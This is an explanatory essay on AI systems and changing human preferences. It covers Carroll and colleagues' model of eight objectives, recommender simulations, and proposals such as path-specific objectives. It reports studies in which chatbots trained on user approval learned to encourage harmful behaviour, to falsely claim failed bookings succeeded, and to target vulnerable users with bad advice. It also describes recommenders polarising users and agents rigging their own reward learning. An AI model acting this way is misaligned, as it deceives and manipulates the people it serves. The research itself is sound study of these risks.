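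Sheng and colleagues instead train a small neural network to summarise the whole history and estimate which goal the animal has at each step. Suppose the network estimates from the history a 70% chance that a mouse is looking for water and a 30% chance that it is going home. The mouse then makes a turn that has a probability of 0.1 if it wants water and 0.8 if it wants to go home. Multiplying each goal's chance by the probability of the turn gives 0.07 for water and 0.24 for home, so the chance that the mouse is going home rises to 0.24/0.31, or 77%. The method assigns every step to goals in this way, re-estimates each goal's reward function from the steps assigned to it, and repeats.

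With three goals, the method found patterns that correspond to seeking water, going home and exploring. It gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for a 2025 method that used a fixed amount of memory and 42% for a version with a single goal. In a simulation where an agent became more likely to give up each time it met a barrier, the new method recovered both of the agent's goals more accurately than a model without memory. A standard method with one reward function recovered the main goal slightly better than the new method, but did worse on the goal of giving up.

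The new method assumes a fixed list of goals, though it makes no assumption about how often they switch. If a mouse acquired a new goal, the method could only attribute its behaviour to the old ones. The researcher also has to choose how many goals to allow, and predictive accuracy is not enough to decide this. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, four goals gave recognisable phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. Predictions kept improving up to six goals, the most that Sheng and colleagues tried, but with five or more the phases became too short to interpret.

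Other researchers limit the number of changes directly. Many sequences of reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm for finding one with the fewest switches. This suits someone who rarely changes their mind, but for someone who often does, it may merge separate changes that the data do not require it to distinguish. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) divides an expert's path through a game of Snake into segments and fits a separate reward function to each, in about nine milliseconds per segment. It assumes that the goal is constant within each segment, so a segment that includes a switch can yield a mixture of two goals or no good fit.

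All these methods infer changes in reward by assuming a fixed account of how the agent pursues it. If that account is wrong, a recurring mistake can look like another goal. Even if it is right, the switches in the maze may not be changes of taste, because a single state-dependent utility function could assign high utility to water when the mouse is thirsty and to home when it is not. To test that explanation, researchers would need to measure the mouse's thirst as well as its path.

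## Which version of a person an AI system should serve

An assistant that knew exactly what its user wanted at every moment, and could predict how each of its actions would change those wants, would still need an objective. Alice's assistant might know that she wanted salads in January, that she wants burgers in June, and that its own soothing words helped to change her mind, but these facts wouldn't determine what it should order. Carroll and colleagues assume such complete knowledge in their formal model, so the problems they find in it can't come from faulty inference.

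### One person with several reward functions

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*.

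A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state *θ*. The transition function becomes *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state the person could reach has its own reward function, which can score any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober driver can judge the act of driving home drunk, and may judge it differently after six beers.

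Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given state as whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person in that state. They doubt that anyone could recover a single "true" reward function, because either the learning method would have to correct for every human bias, or researchers would have to question people in an ideal state of mind that nobody reaches.

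If one policy is best by all the reward functions a person could have, the system can simply follow it. If no policy is, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*, and the designer has to decide whose scores count. In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy material or do nothing. The material makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores are:

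| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy material |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops believing it. So no policy is best by both sets of scores.

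### Adding up satisfaction as it happens

One natural proposal is to score each moment by what the person wants at that moment and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. If Bob starts in his natural state, the first piece of conspiracy material scores −100. Each later piece scores 100, because by then the conspiracy theorist is doing the scoring. Over *H* steps, the totals are

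influence: −100 + 100 × (*H* − 1)

inaction: 10 × *H*

Over two steps, influence totals 0 and inaction 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. Over three steps, influence totals 100 and inaction 30, so it converts him. (An appendix to the paper lists influencing Bob as optimal at every horizon, but with these scores it is not optimal over one or two steps.)

A defender of real-time reward could say that if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. But that requires putting both Bobs' scores on one scale, the same difficulty Pettigrew faced in averaging a person's selves. The defender could add that if Bob minded so much, he should have scored the first step much lower, to allow for all the years he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores to outweigh Bob's, and the two could keep adjusting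 their scores forever.

Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of the person opposes. Suppose a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being changed scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions prefer inaction. Over three steps, leaving the person alone totals 15, while influencing them twice and then doing nothing totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences them, because the changed person gives both options higher scores.

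Treating *θ* as part of the world would not avoid these problems, because the resulting single reward function most naturally amounts to real-time reward. It would also leave open how to score a step on which the person changes. When Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, he begins the step in one cognitive state and ends it in another, and whether the step was good depends on which state is used to evaluate it.

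Carroll and colleagues also prove that any rule for scoring whole histories can be converted into an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies. Each state in this process records everything that has happened so far, and the entire score is given as a reward on the last step. A single reward function can therefore always represent the designer's decision, but the designer has to choose the scoring rule first.

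### Serving the person who gave the instructions

If real-time reward gives the system a reason to make Bob easier to please, we could instead score everything by the preferences he started with, which is called *initial reward*. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, the system will keep showing him conspiracy material, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because he will keep asking for the material as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

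Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a person make soup. Each dish needs three onions and one plate, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Suppose they start out enjoying only delivering plates. A robot that maximised initial reward would have a reason to stop them putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would help the team, because they might start to like it. A robot that maximised real-time reward would have a reason to keep them from delivering plates until they gave in and learned to enjoy delivering onions, since each dish offers three chances to deliver an onion and only one to deliver a plate.

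Maximizing initial reward can also lead an assistant to change a person, although this objective is supposed to leave the person alone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still get him writing and keep him at it. He will then score his life at −10 on every step, but these scores will not count. An assistant maximizing real-time reward would leave Derek alone, so that objective gives a better answer than initial reward for Derek, but a worse one for Bob.

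Whether the assistant influenced Derek depends on how he would have developed without it. The model therefore includes an *inaction policy*, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences a person if, compared with inaction, it changes the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states they might go through. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best under it influences the person.

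This definition includes side effects. Suppose a system's only goal is to behave unpredictably, and its unpredictability makes users anxious. The system has an influence incentive under this definition, even though their anxiety does not serve its goal. Some earlier definitions would not count this as an influence incentive. Under those definitions, initial reward would not create one in Derek's case either, because the assistant's goal is to get poetry from him, and his dislike of it does not serve that goal. The difference hardly matters to Derek, who comes to dislike poetry either way.

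### Looking further ahead

Optimizing real-time reward is safe for Bob as long as the system plans no more than two steps ahead. This suggests using a short horizon, which does prevent some kinds of influence. A system that plans only one step ahead can't learn to make someone slowly dependent on it over fifty steps. But a short horizon also prevents the system from learning useful long-term strategies, such as teaching a difficult subject over fifty lessons.

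Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the opposite case, a system that looks very far ahead. The theorem assumes a finite world without chance events and a person with two possible cognitive states, who starts in one and can never return to it after leaving. Suppose each version of the person scores their own life, and the changed person's best possible long-run average score is higher than the unchanged person's. If the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will then change the person.

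This is because changing someone loses points once, while the gain continues. If the change loses 1,000 points and each later step gains 1, the gains make up for the loss after about 1,000 steps. The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, because he returns to his natural state when the system stops, but the arithmetic in his case is similar.

Shortening a system's planning horizon can make other kinds of influence more likely. Suppose a trusting reader rates clickbait 6 and ordinary news 5. Clickbait destroys their trust until they next read ordinary news, and while they are disillusioned they rate news 3 and clickbait 1. (The paper has a similar example, but these numbers are invented.) A system that plans only one step ahead shows clickbait, then news, then clickbait again, and averages 4.5. A system that plans further ahead shows news at every step but the last, and averages 5 over those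 steps. It shows clickbait on the last step because losing the reader's trust can no longer lower any later ratings.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon may also let a recommender learn to make people addicted. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, influence is impossible over one step, possible but not worthwhile over two to five, best over six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen onwards. In another, influence is best whenever the number of steps is odd. There is therefore no general rule for choosing a safe horizon.

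Designers may not know what horizon their system has. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it picked the one it predicted would lead to the most viewing over the whole session. If developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will approach the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose. Real recommenders have inaccurate predictions and changing audiences, so nobody knows how close they come to that policy.

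### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the formulas below, *R*(*θ*, *t*) is the score that the person in cognitive state *θ* gives to what happens at step *t*. The person's state is *θ*₀ at the start, *θₜ* at step *t* and *θ*_H at the end. The sums run over all steps, and the system maximises their expected value.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Similar methods |
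|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(*θₜ*, *t*) | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks |
| Final reward | Σ *R*(*θ*_H, *t*) | Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*(*θ*₀, *t*) | Learning a reward function first, then maximising it over long conversations |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ *P*(*θ* at step *t* under inaction) × *R*(*θ*, *t*) | Two research proposals from 2022 |
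| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *R*(*θₜ*, *t*), using only policies that leave the person's development as it would be under inaction | None; the paper introduces it |
| Myopic reward | *R*(*θₜ*, *t*), one step at a time | Most recommenders in use; training chatbots one reply at a time |
| Privileged reward | Σ *R*(*θ*\*, *t*) for one chosen cognitive state *θ*\* | Methods that try to remove people's biases from the data |
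| ParetoUD | No single sum; the policy must satisfy two conditions, explained below | None; the paper introduces it |

The case for *final reward* is that people often judge things better in hindsight. But it ignores the preferences of the person's earlier selves, so it gives the system even more freedom to change the person than real-time reward does. Converting Bob earns more reward than leaving him alone on the first step, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would score his conversion at 100, while Bob left alone would score inaction at 10.

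*Natural-shifts reward* is meant to avoid lock-in without letting the system shape the preferences used to score it. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. A teenager's assistant would therefore adapt as the teenager grew older. But serving people's natural preferences can still mean influencing them in ways they will regret. Left alone, Derek would go on wanting to be a poet, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. And if someone would naturally have become more bitter with age, the system is scored by the preferences of that more bitter person.

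*Constrained real-time reward* rules out any influence on a person's preferences. It seems the safest way to use real-time reward, but it also rules out influence that people want. For example, a reading tutor could not help a pupil come to love books sooner than she would have without the tutor. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this objective allows is inaction.

*Myopic reward* considers only the current step. The hope is that a system that doesn't plan ahead has no reason to change anyone's preferences, but the clickbait example shows how this can fail. Myopic reward also serves whatever preferences the person already has, so the system would keep showing Bob conspiracy material if he were already a conspiracy theorist.

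With *privileged reward*, the designer picks one cognitive state and trusts it throughout. That state could be an ideal one, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This works if the designer picks well, but the objective doesn't help the designer choose. Optimizing it can also lead the person away from the chosen state. If we trust the Derek who longs to be a poet, the system will turn him into the Derek who hates it.

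*ParetoUD* stands for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

*EU*(*θ*, policy) ≥ *EU*(*θ*, inaction) for every reachable *θ*

where *EU* is the expected total score. The Pareto condition then excludes any policy if another unambiguously desirable one is better by some cognitive state's scores and worse by none. This allows some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can talk Taylor into either career, and the cook and the teacher would each prefer their own, but they agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits either career and rules out doing nothing. It never has to decide how one self's points compare with another's.

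This is what the objectives lead to in the three main examples, if Bob starts in his natural state and the reader starts out trusting:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him, over three steps or more | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait on the last step |
| Final | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
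| Natural-shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait while the reader is trusting |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen Bob | Depends on the chosen Derek | Depends on the chosen reader |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid unwanted influence in all three cases, each time by choosing what the paper defines as inaction.

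### How closely real training matches

Carroll and colleagues say that their comparison with existing methods is loose. How they classify the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback depends on how a step is defined. If each step is a word or part of a word, they count the training as similar to final reward, because the rater judges the answer after reading all of it. If each step is a whole reply, they count the same training as similar to myopic reward, because it deals with one reply at a time.

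To match a method to an objective, they also make three idealised assumptions. The system must have enough information about a person to work out their cognitive state, everyone's preferences must change according to the same rules, and training must cover every situation and cognitive state in which people might start. These assumptions are more plausible for a recommender with years of someone's viewing history than for a chatbot whose raters never appear in the conversations they judge. The chatbot's direct incentive is to influence the rater, who may be a contractor rather than the eventual user.

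When the assumptions fail, training produces a reward function that mixes the views of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues treat this as a privileged reward that nobody chose, and think it unlikely to strike the right balance by luck. That is reasonable, but weaker than the claim that recommenders maximise real-time reward or that chatbots maximise final reward. Flattery by chatbots and clickbait in recommenders are consistent with their analysis, but both also have simpler explanations, since people like praise and click on surprising headlines even if their preferences never change.

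### Does every objective have to fail?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are very simple, but one bad case is enough to show that an objective isn't safe everywhere, though not how often it would go wrong. The results also depend heavily on the scores. If Bob the conspiracy theorist gave the material 20 instead of 100, converting him would be worthwhile for the system only from the thirteenth step, and if he gave it 9, it would never be worthwhile. Real-time reward might be adequate for a system that helps people find train times.

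The eight objectives also leave out other possibilities, such as Pettigrew's weighted average of selves and *minimax regret*, which picks the policy whose largest shortfall, by any self's scores, is smallest. Carroll and colleagues mention minimax regret and expect it to have similar problems. Bob's example supports this. Over three steps, inaction throughout falls 600 points short of what the conspiracy theorist would like best, and conspiracy material throughout falls 330 short of the natural Bob's ideal. The fixed plan with the smallest maximum shortfall, 220, is to show him the material twice and leave him alone once, which nobody would consider a sensible compromise.

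A more general argument for their conclusion uses a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, even when rating what the trainer does while she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. But an objective that depends only on the structure of the problem must treat the two cases the same way, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

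One could reply that the model leaves out relevant differences between the cases, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly good for people. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant for a system that deals with hobbies, politics and travel. This seems right about a single formula for all situations, but it is less of a problem for a designer who is willing to build in the difference between conspiracy theories and exercise. The designer would then be making a moral judgement, as the paper says someone must. Some people will also think that Diana has every right not to exercise.

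The two cautious objectives depend heavily on what counts as doing nothing. In the clickbait example, the paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction because a simple recommender based on readers' votes would show it by default, though it acknowledges that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, the constrained objective would require leaving readers as disillusioned as clickbait would have left them. ParetoUD would show clickbait at every step, because the trusting reader prefers it to news and can veto anything else. So these objectives gave the right answer partly because the chosen baseline already contained it. Researchers who study the effects of social media have the same difficulty choosing a baseline, and have compared recommenders with newest-first feeds, random posts, and having no account.

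ParetoUD also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose the system could persuade Taylor to love being stuck. Even if it never does, that Taylor is a possible future self who would rate both careers below inaction, so ParetoUD would no longer let the system help Taylor choose. The more ways a system has of changing people, the more such selves are possible, so ParetoUD could become more restrictive as AI becomes more capable.

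ParetoUD is not always cautious enough, either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD recommends this because every possible Charlie compares the amounts of water and thinks two units are better than one. But Charlie scored his old life at −1 before he became anxious, and he scores his new one at −5. His anxiety lowers his score equally however much he drinks, so it doesn't affect his comparison of the two amounts. Carroll and colleagues say that ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any self, but this is true only if each self measures harm by comparing the result with inaction, and that comparison leaves out what it is like to become a different self.

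### Preferences about being influenced

Charlie's case suggests a gap in the model, which lets a person score what a system does but not directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. Bob can say that he doesn't want conspiracy material, for example, but has no way to say that he would accept changing his mind after reading both sides but not after six months of influence from a recommender. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes between reward functions.

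Kanwal and Tran take up this suggestion. They think influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable", and they criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction. They overstate this when they say inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, since inaction doesn't satisfy it in Taylor's case, where every self prefers something else. But they are right that a system people talk to every day can't avoid influencing them, so designers need to say which influence is acceptable.

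They propose that a system should maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how it may change the person. One limit, *inner coherence*, restricts the total conflict between someone's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. Another, *reflective endorsement*, can be written as

*D*(*τ*; *θ*_T) ≤ *ε*

where *τ* is everything that happened, *θ*_T is the person's preferences at the end, *D* is how dissatisfied those preferences make them with what happened, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow.

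This test has the same weakness as final reward. Bob the conspiracy theorist is delighted with how things turned out, so his case passes. He may also have less inner conflict than before, as people who explain everything with one theory often do. To protect him, we would also need to ask him beforehand, which would bring the test close to ParetoUD again.

Another part of Kanwal and Tran's proposal is more promising for Bob. They represent a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and want changes in preference to rest on sound beliefs. Bob and Diana have identical numbers partly because *θ* combines beliefs with everything else. If we record beliefs separately, we can see that Bob now has false beliefs, while Diana only has more energy. This wouldn't help with Derek, who may have been right about everything except whether he would enjoy it.

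Carroll and colleagues don't think the lack of a perfect objective makes the task hopeless. People usually do an acceptable job of helping friends and children whose preferences change, without a theory of which preferences to serve. Voting theorists have proved that no voting system meets every reasonable requirement, yet countries still hold elections. An AI system might similarly make acceptable compromises without being optimal by any formula, though we would need some way to check that the compromises were acceptable not only to people whose preferences it had already changed.

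### What people wanted then, or what they want now

"Serve what people want" is ambiguous. *Static alignment* means serving the particular things people wanted when developers trained the system, while *dynamic alignment* means serving whatever people come to want. If people later decided that fish welfare mattered as much as dog welfare, only a dynamically aligned system would change its behaviour. Philosophers call these two kinds of reading *de re* and *de dicto*. For example, a customer who asks a bookshop to send her father the bestselling novel at Christmas could mean today's bestseller (*de re*) or whichever novel is the bestseller by Christmas (*de dicto*).

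Static alignment is close to initial reward and has a similar weakness, since the system does best if people never change their minds. It suits a few narrow tasks, such as warning people away from buried nuclear waste, where anyone who wants to change the system's goal probably intends harm. For a general assistant that people might use for decades, dynamic alignment seems better, because people learn things and their circumstances change. Tomašev and colleagues draw this conclusion from simulations in which assistants that relied on outdated information about their users held those users back.

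But their model leaves out the main danger of dynamic alignment, because the assistants in it don't choose their actions to maximise anything. A system that tried to maximise people's satisfaction with whatever they came to want would have a reason to make them want things that are easy to provide, as in Bob's case. It would also have to keep monitoring people to find out what they wanted, and many might not want to be monitored.

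Dynamic alignment doesn't specify one objective, either. Real-time, final and myopic reward all follow people's changing preferences, but they give different results in Derek's case. Even at a single moment, Alice may want a burger and also want to be someone who doesn't eat burgers.

Developers can at least test whether an assistant notices that a preference has changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) does this with simulated users whose preferences change over months of conversation. Life events cause the changes, and one event can change several related preferences. The old preferences remain in the conversations as distractors, so the test can reveal whether an assistant still relies on them. Because the assistant causes none of these changes, it can safely treat the latest preference as the right one. With Bob, the same habit would lead it to accept his new interest in conspiracy theories as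 an ordinary update, unless it also tracked what it had been showing him.

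## Whether AI systems shift preferences, and proposals to prevent it

Bob's conversion is a hypothetical example. To find out whether real AI systems change people this way, researchers would have to distinguish three things that usually change together: what someone believes, their opinion on a question, and what they want for its own sake. The best-known experiments measure only the first two.

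### Experiments on people

Tomašev and colleagues cite three experiments on persuasion. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues compared the language model GPT-4 with human debaters. When GPT-4 had basic demographic information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

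Costello's experiment measured belief. Someone who stops believing that doctors are hiding a cure may become willing to see a doctor, but that change is driven by belief, like the diner's when the fish turns out to be old. Opinions are harder to classify. Someone GPT-4 persuades to support a carbon tax may have learned something about taxes or may have come to care more about the climate, and higher agreement doesn't show which. The system in the debates was also trying to persuade, whereas Alice's assistant changed her mind as a by-product of trying to satisfy her.

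Research on social media comes closer to everyday use. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering what the feed showed changed the emotions people expressed in their own posts. In another experiment, run before the 2018 American elections, people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This is good evidence that the platform affects people, but these users lost their friends' posts and a daily habit as well as the ranking algorithm, so the effects can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

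Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders shift preferences in undesirable ways in practice. Such a measurement requires knowing what people want, which researchers can't observe directly, and what they would have wanted without the recommender's influence. Researchers can know both for simulated users, whose preferences they define themselves.

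### What recommenders learn from simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. A recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. At first, the strongly left-wing user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Drawing on research into polarisation on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made users keener on articles from their own side.

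The recommender learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their preferences, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and afterwards went back to left-wing ones. An example with an invented figure for the polarising effect shows how this can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles, each with a 40% chance of being clicked, would get 12 clicks. If showing ten right-wing articles raised that chance to the invented figure of 75%, the recommender would get 1 click from those ten and 15 from the remaining twenty left-wing articles, or 16 in total. It used the same kind of strategy on every user except the centrist.

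In Kasirzadeh and Evans's terms, a recommender exploits *user tampering* if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on what users later wanted. Their definition covers more than taste, because they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. For their simulation, they chose a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually. The larger systems in commercial use have no such guarantee. The simulation is therefore evidence that a capable learner will polarise people if doing so increases its reward, but whether it does on a real platform depends on how real users respond.

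The 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues gave the recommender a different incentive to shift preferences. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that suited what the recommender offered, and users with certain preferences were easier to please because they chose more predictably. A recommender that planned ahead drove nearly all users towards one of these sets of preferences, and one that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers had again built in the opportunity to shift preferences, and they say that not every real setting will contain one.

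### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Chatbot developers can train on feedback from users as well as from paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a language model might learn from user feedback. Other language models played the users. In each round, they talked to the chatbot, a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training, and gave especially good conversations a thumbs up and especially bad ones a thumbs down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings after each round.

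Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users said they were tempted by drugs or violence and liked encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, it learned to say the booking had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues admit that this last set-up is unrealistic.

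A later experiment used more realistic therapy conversations, in which most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and give bad advice only to them. A model has less opportunity to do this with paid raters, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

These results concern approval more than preference change. A therapy conversation consisted of one reply and a rating, so the chatbot's reward could not depend on what the user later came to want. The chatbot mostly served wants that vulnerable users already had, and in the booking case it gave users a false belief. Only the conversations about trying something new resemble Alice's case. Training over up to ten turns, which would leave more room for changing people, was too unstable to produce noticeably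 worse behaviour.

Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, barely changed the behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

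Williams and colleagues say they did not study real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions. That study involved real people, but it provides evidence about their beliefs rather than their preferences.

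### Penalising unnatural change

If a recommender gets more reward by changing people's preferences, its designers can change how it is rewarded. Carroll and colleagues score each recommendation against three sets of preferences: those the user has at that moment, those the user started with, and those the user would have had by then if recommendations had been random. They call the last set "natural". The recommender maximises the sum of these scores.

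Suppose a recommender could turn a gardener into a fan of angry political videos. The videos might score 9 by the fan's new preferences, 1 by the gardener's original preferences and 2 by the natural ones, for a total of 12. Gardening videos might score 6, 7 and 6 on the same measures, for a total of 19. A recommender that counted only present enjoyment would make the change, but one that maximised the sum would not.

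In the simulation, the average scores over ten recommendations were:

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By original preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next click | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Plans ahead | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Considers only the next click, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

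The penalty kept users much closer to their original and natural preferences. It also reduced engagement by about 30% for the recommender that planned ahead. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might disagree. The recommender's high total is weak evidence by itself, because they trained it to maximise that total.

These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would first have to predict how its users' preferences might change, so the researchers also trained a model to do this from records of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but its estimate was least accurate for the recommender trained without the penalty, which was the most important one to detect. It estimated that recommender's total at 7.2, when the true total was 3.4.

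The main weakness is the idea of a natural course, because a random feed also influences people. In this simulation, it moved them towards a different point from the one the recommenders favoured. Like constrained real-time reward, the penalty discourages changes people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept this, since they intend only to list some changes that seem safe and treat other changes with suspicion.

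### Taking away the reason to change people

A penalty gives a system a reason to hold people near a chosen path. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, want it to have no reason to push them in any direction. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it. People's preferences are a leading example. In simplified notation, the system scores an action *a* by

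*V*(*a*) = E[*R*(*S*ₐ, *Z*₀)]

where E stands for the average over chance, *S*ₐ is the rest of the world after action *a*, and *Z*₀ is the delicate part as it would have been after some default action. Any reward that the system would gain by changing the delicate part drops out.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. The new agent calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short path. Similarly, Alice's assistant would score its soothing words as though she still worried about her diet, so it would gain nothing by ending the worry.

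The objective proposed by Farquhar and colleagues removes a system's incentive to change users' preferences as a means to reward, but the system may still change them as a side effect. This is safe only if the preferences are what they call *stable*, meaning that they come to no harm when nobody is trying to influence them. In their test, simulated users became more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. The new objective slowed this drift without making recommendations much less accurate, but the drift continued, as it did to some extent even with random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people meet influences from many directions. They also describe a user for whom the most interesting material happens to be radicalising, and their method would not protect that user.

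*Z*₀ is also difficult to calculate, because beyond a single step, designers can't determine from experiments alone what someone's preferences would have been. They need a simulation or further assumptions.

### Learning that the system cannot steer

The problem takes another form when a system is still learning its goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would bring the child 10 points and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother, and so chooses the answer it is supposed to be learning.

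"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" (Armstrong et al., 2020) calls a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it expects to end up with. Ruling this out isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its own side loses. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is still one half, so on average it hasn't shifted anything, but it can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier. To prevent this too, learning must be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the agent only discovers facts about the world that its actions can't alter.

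Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the agent's goal on what would have happened without the agent. For example, an agent told to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write that goal itself. If it is instead told to pursue the goal that *would have been* written had it never been switched on, writing in the envelope doesn't change its goal.

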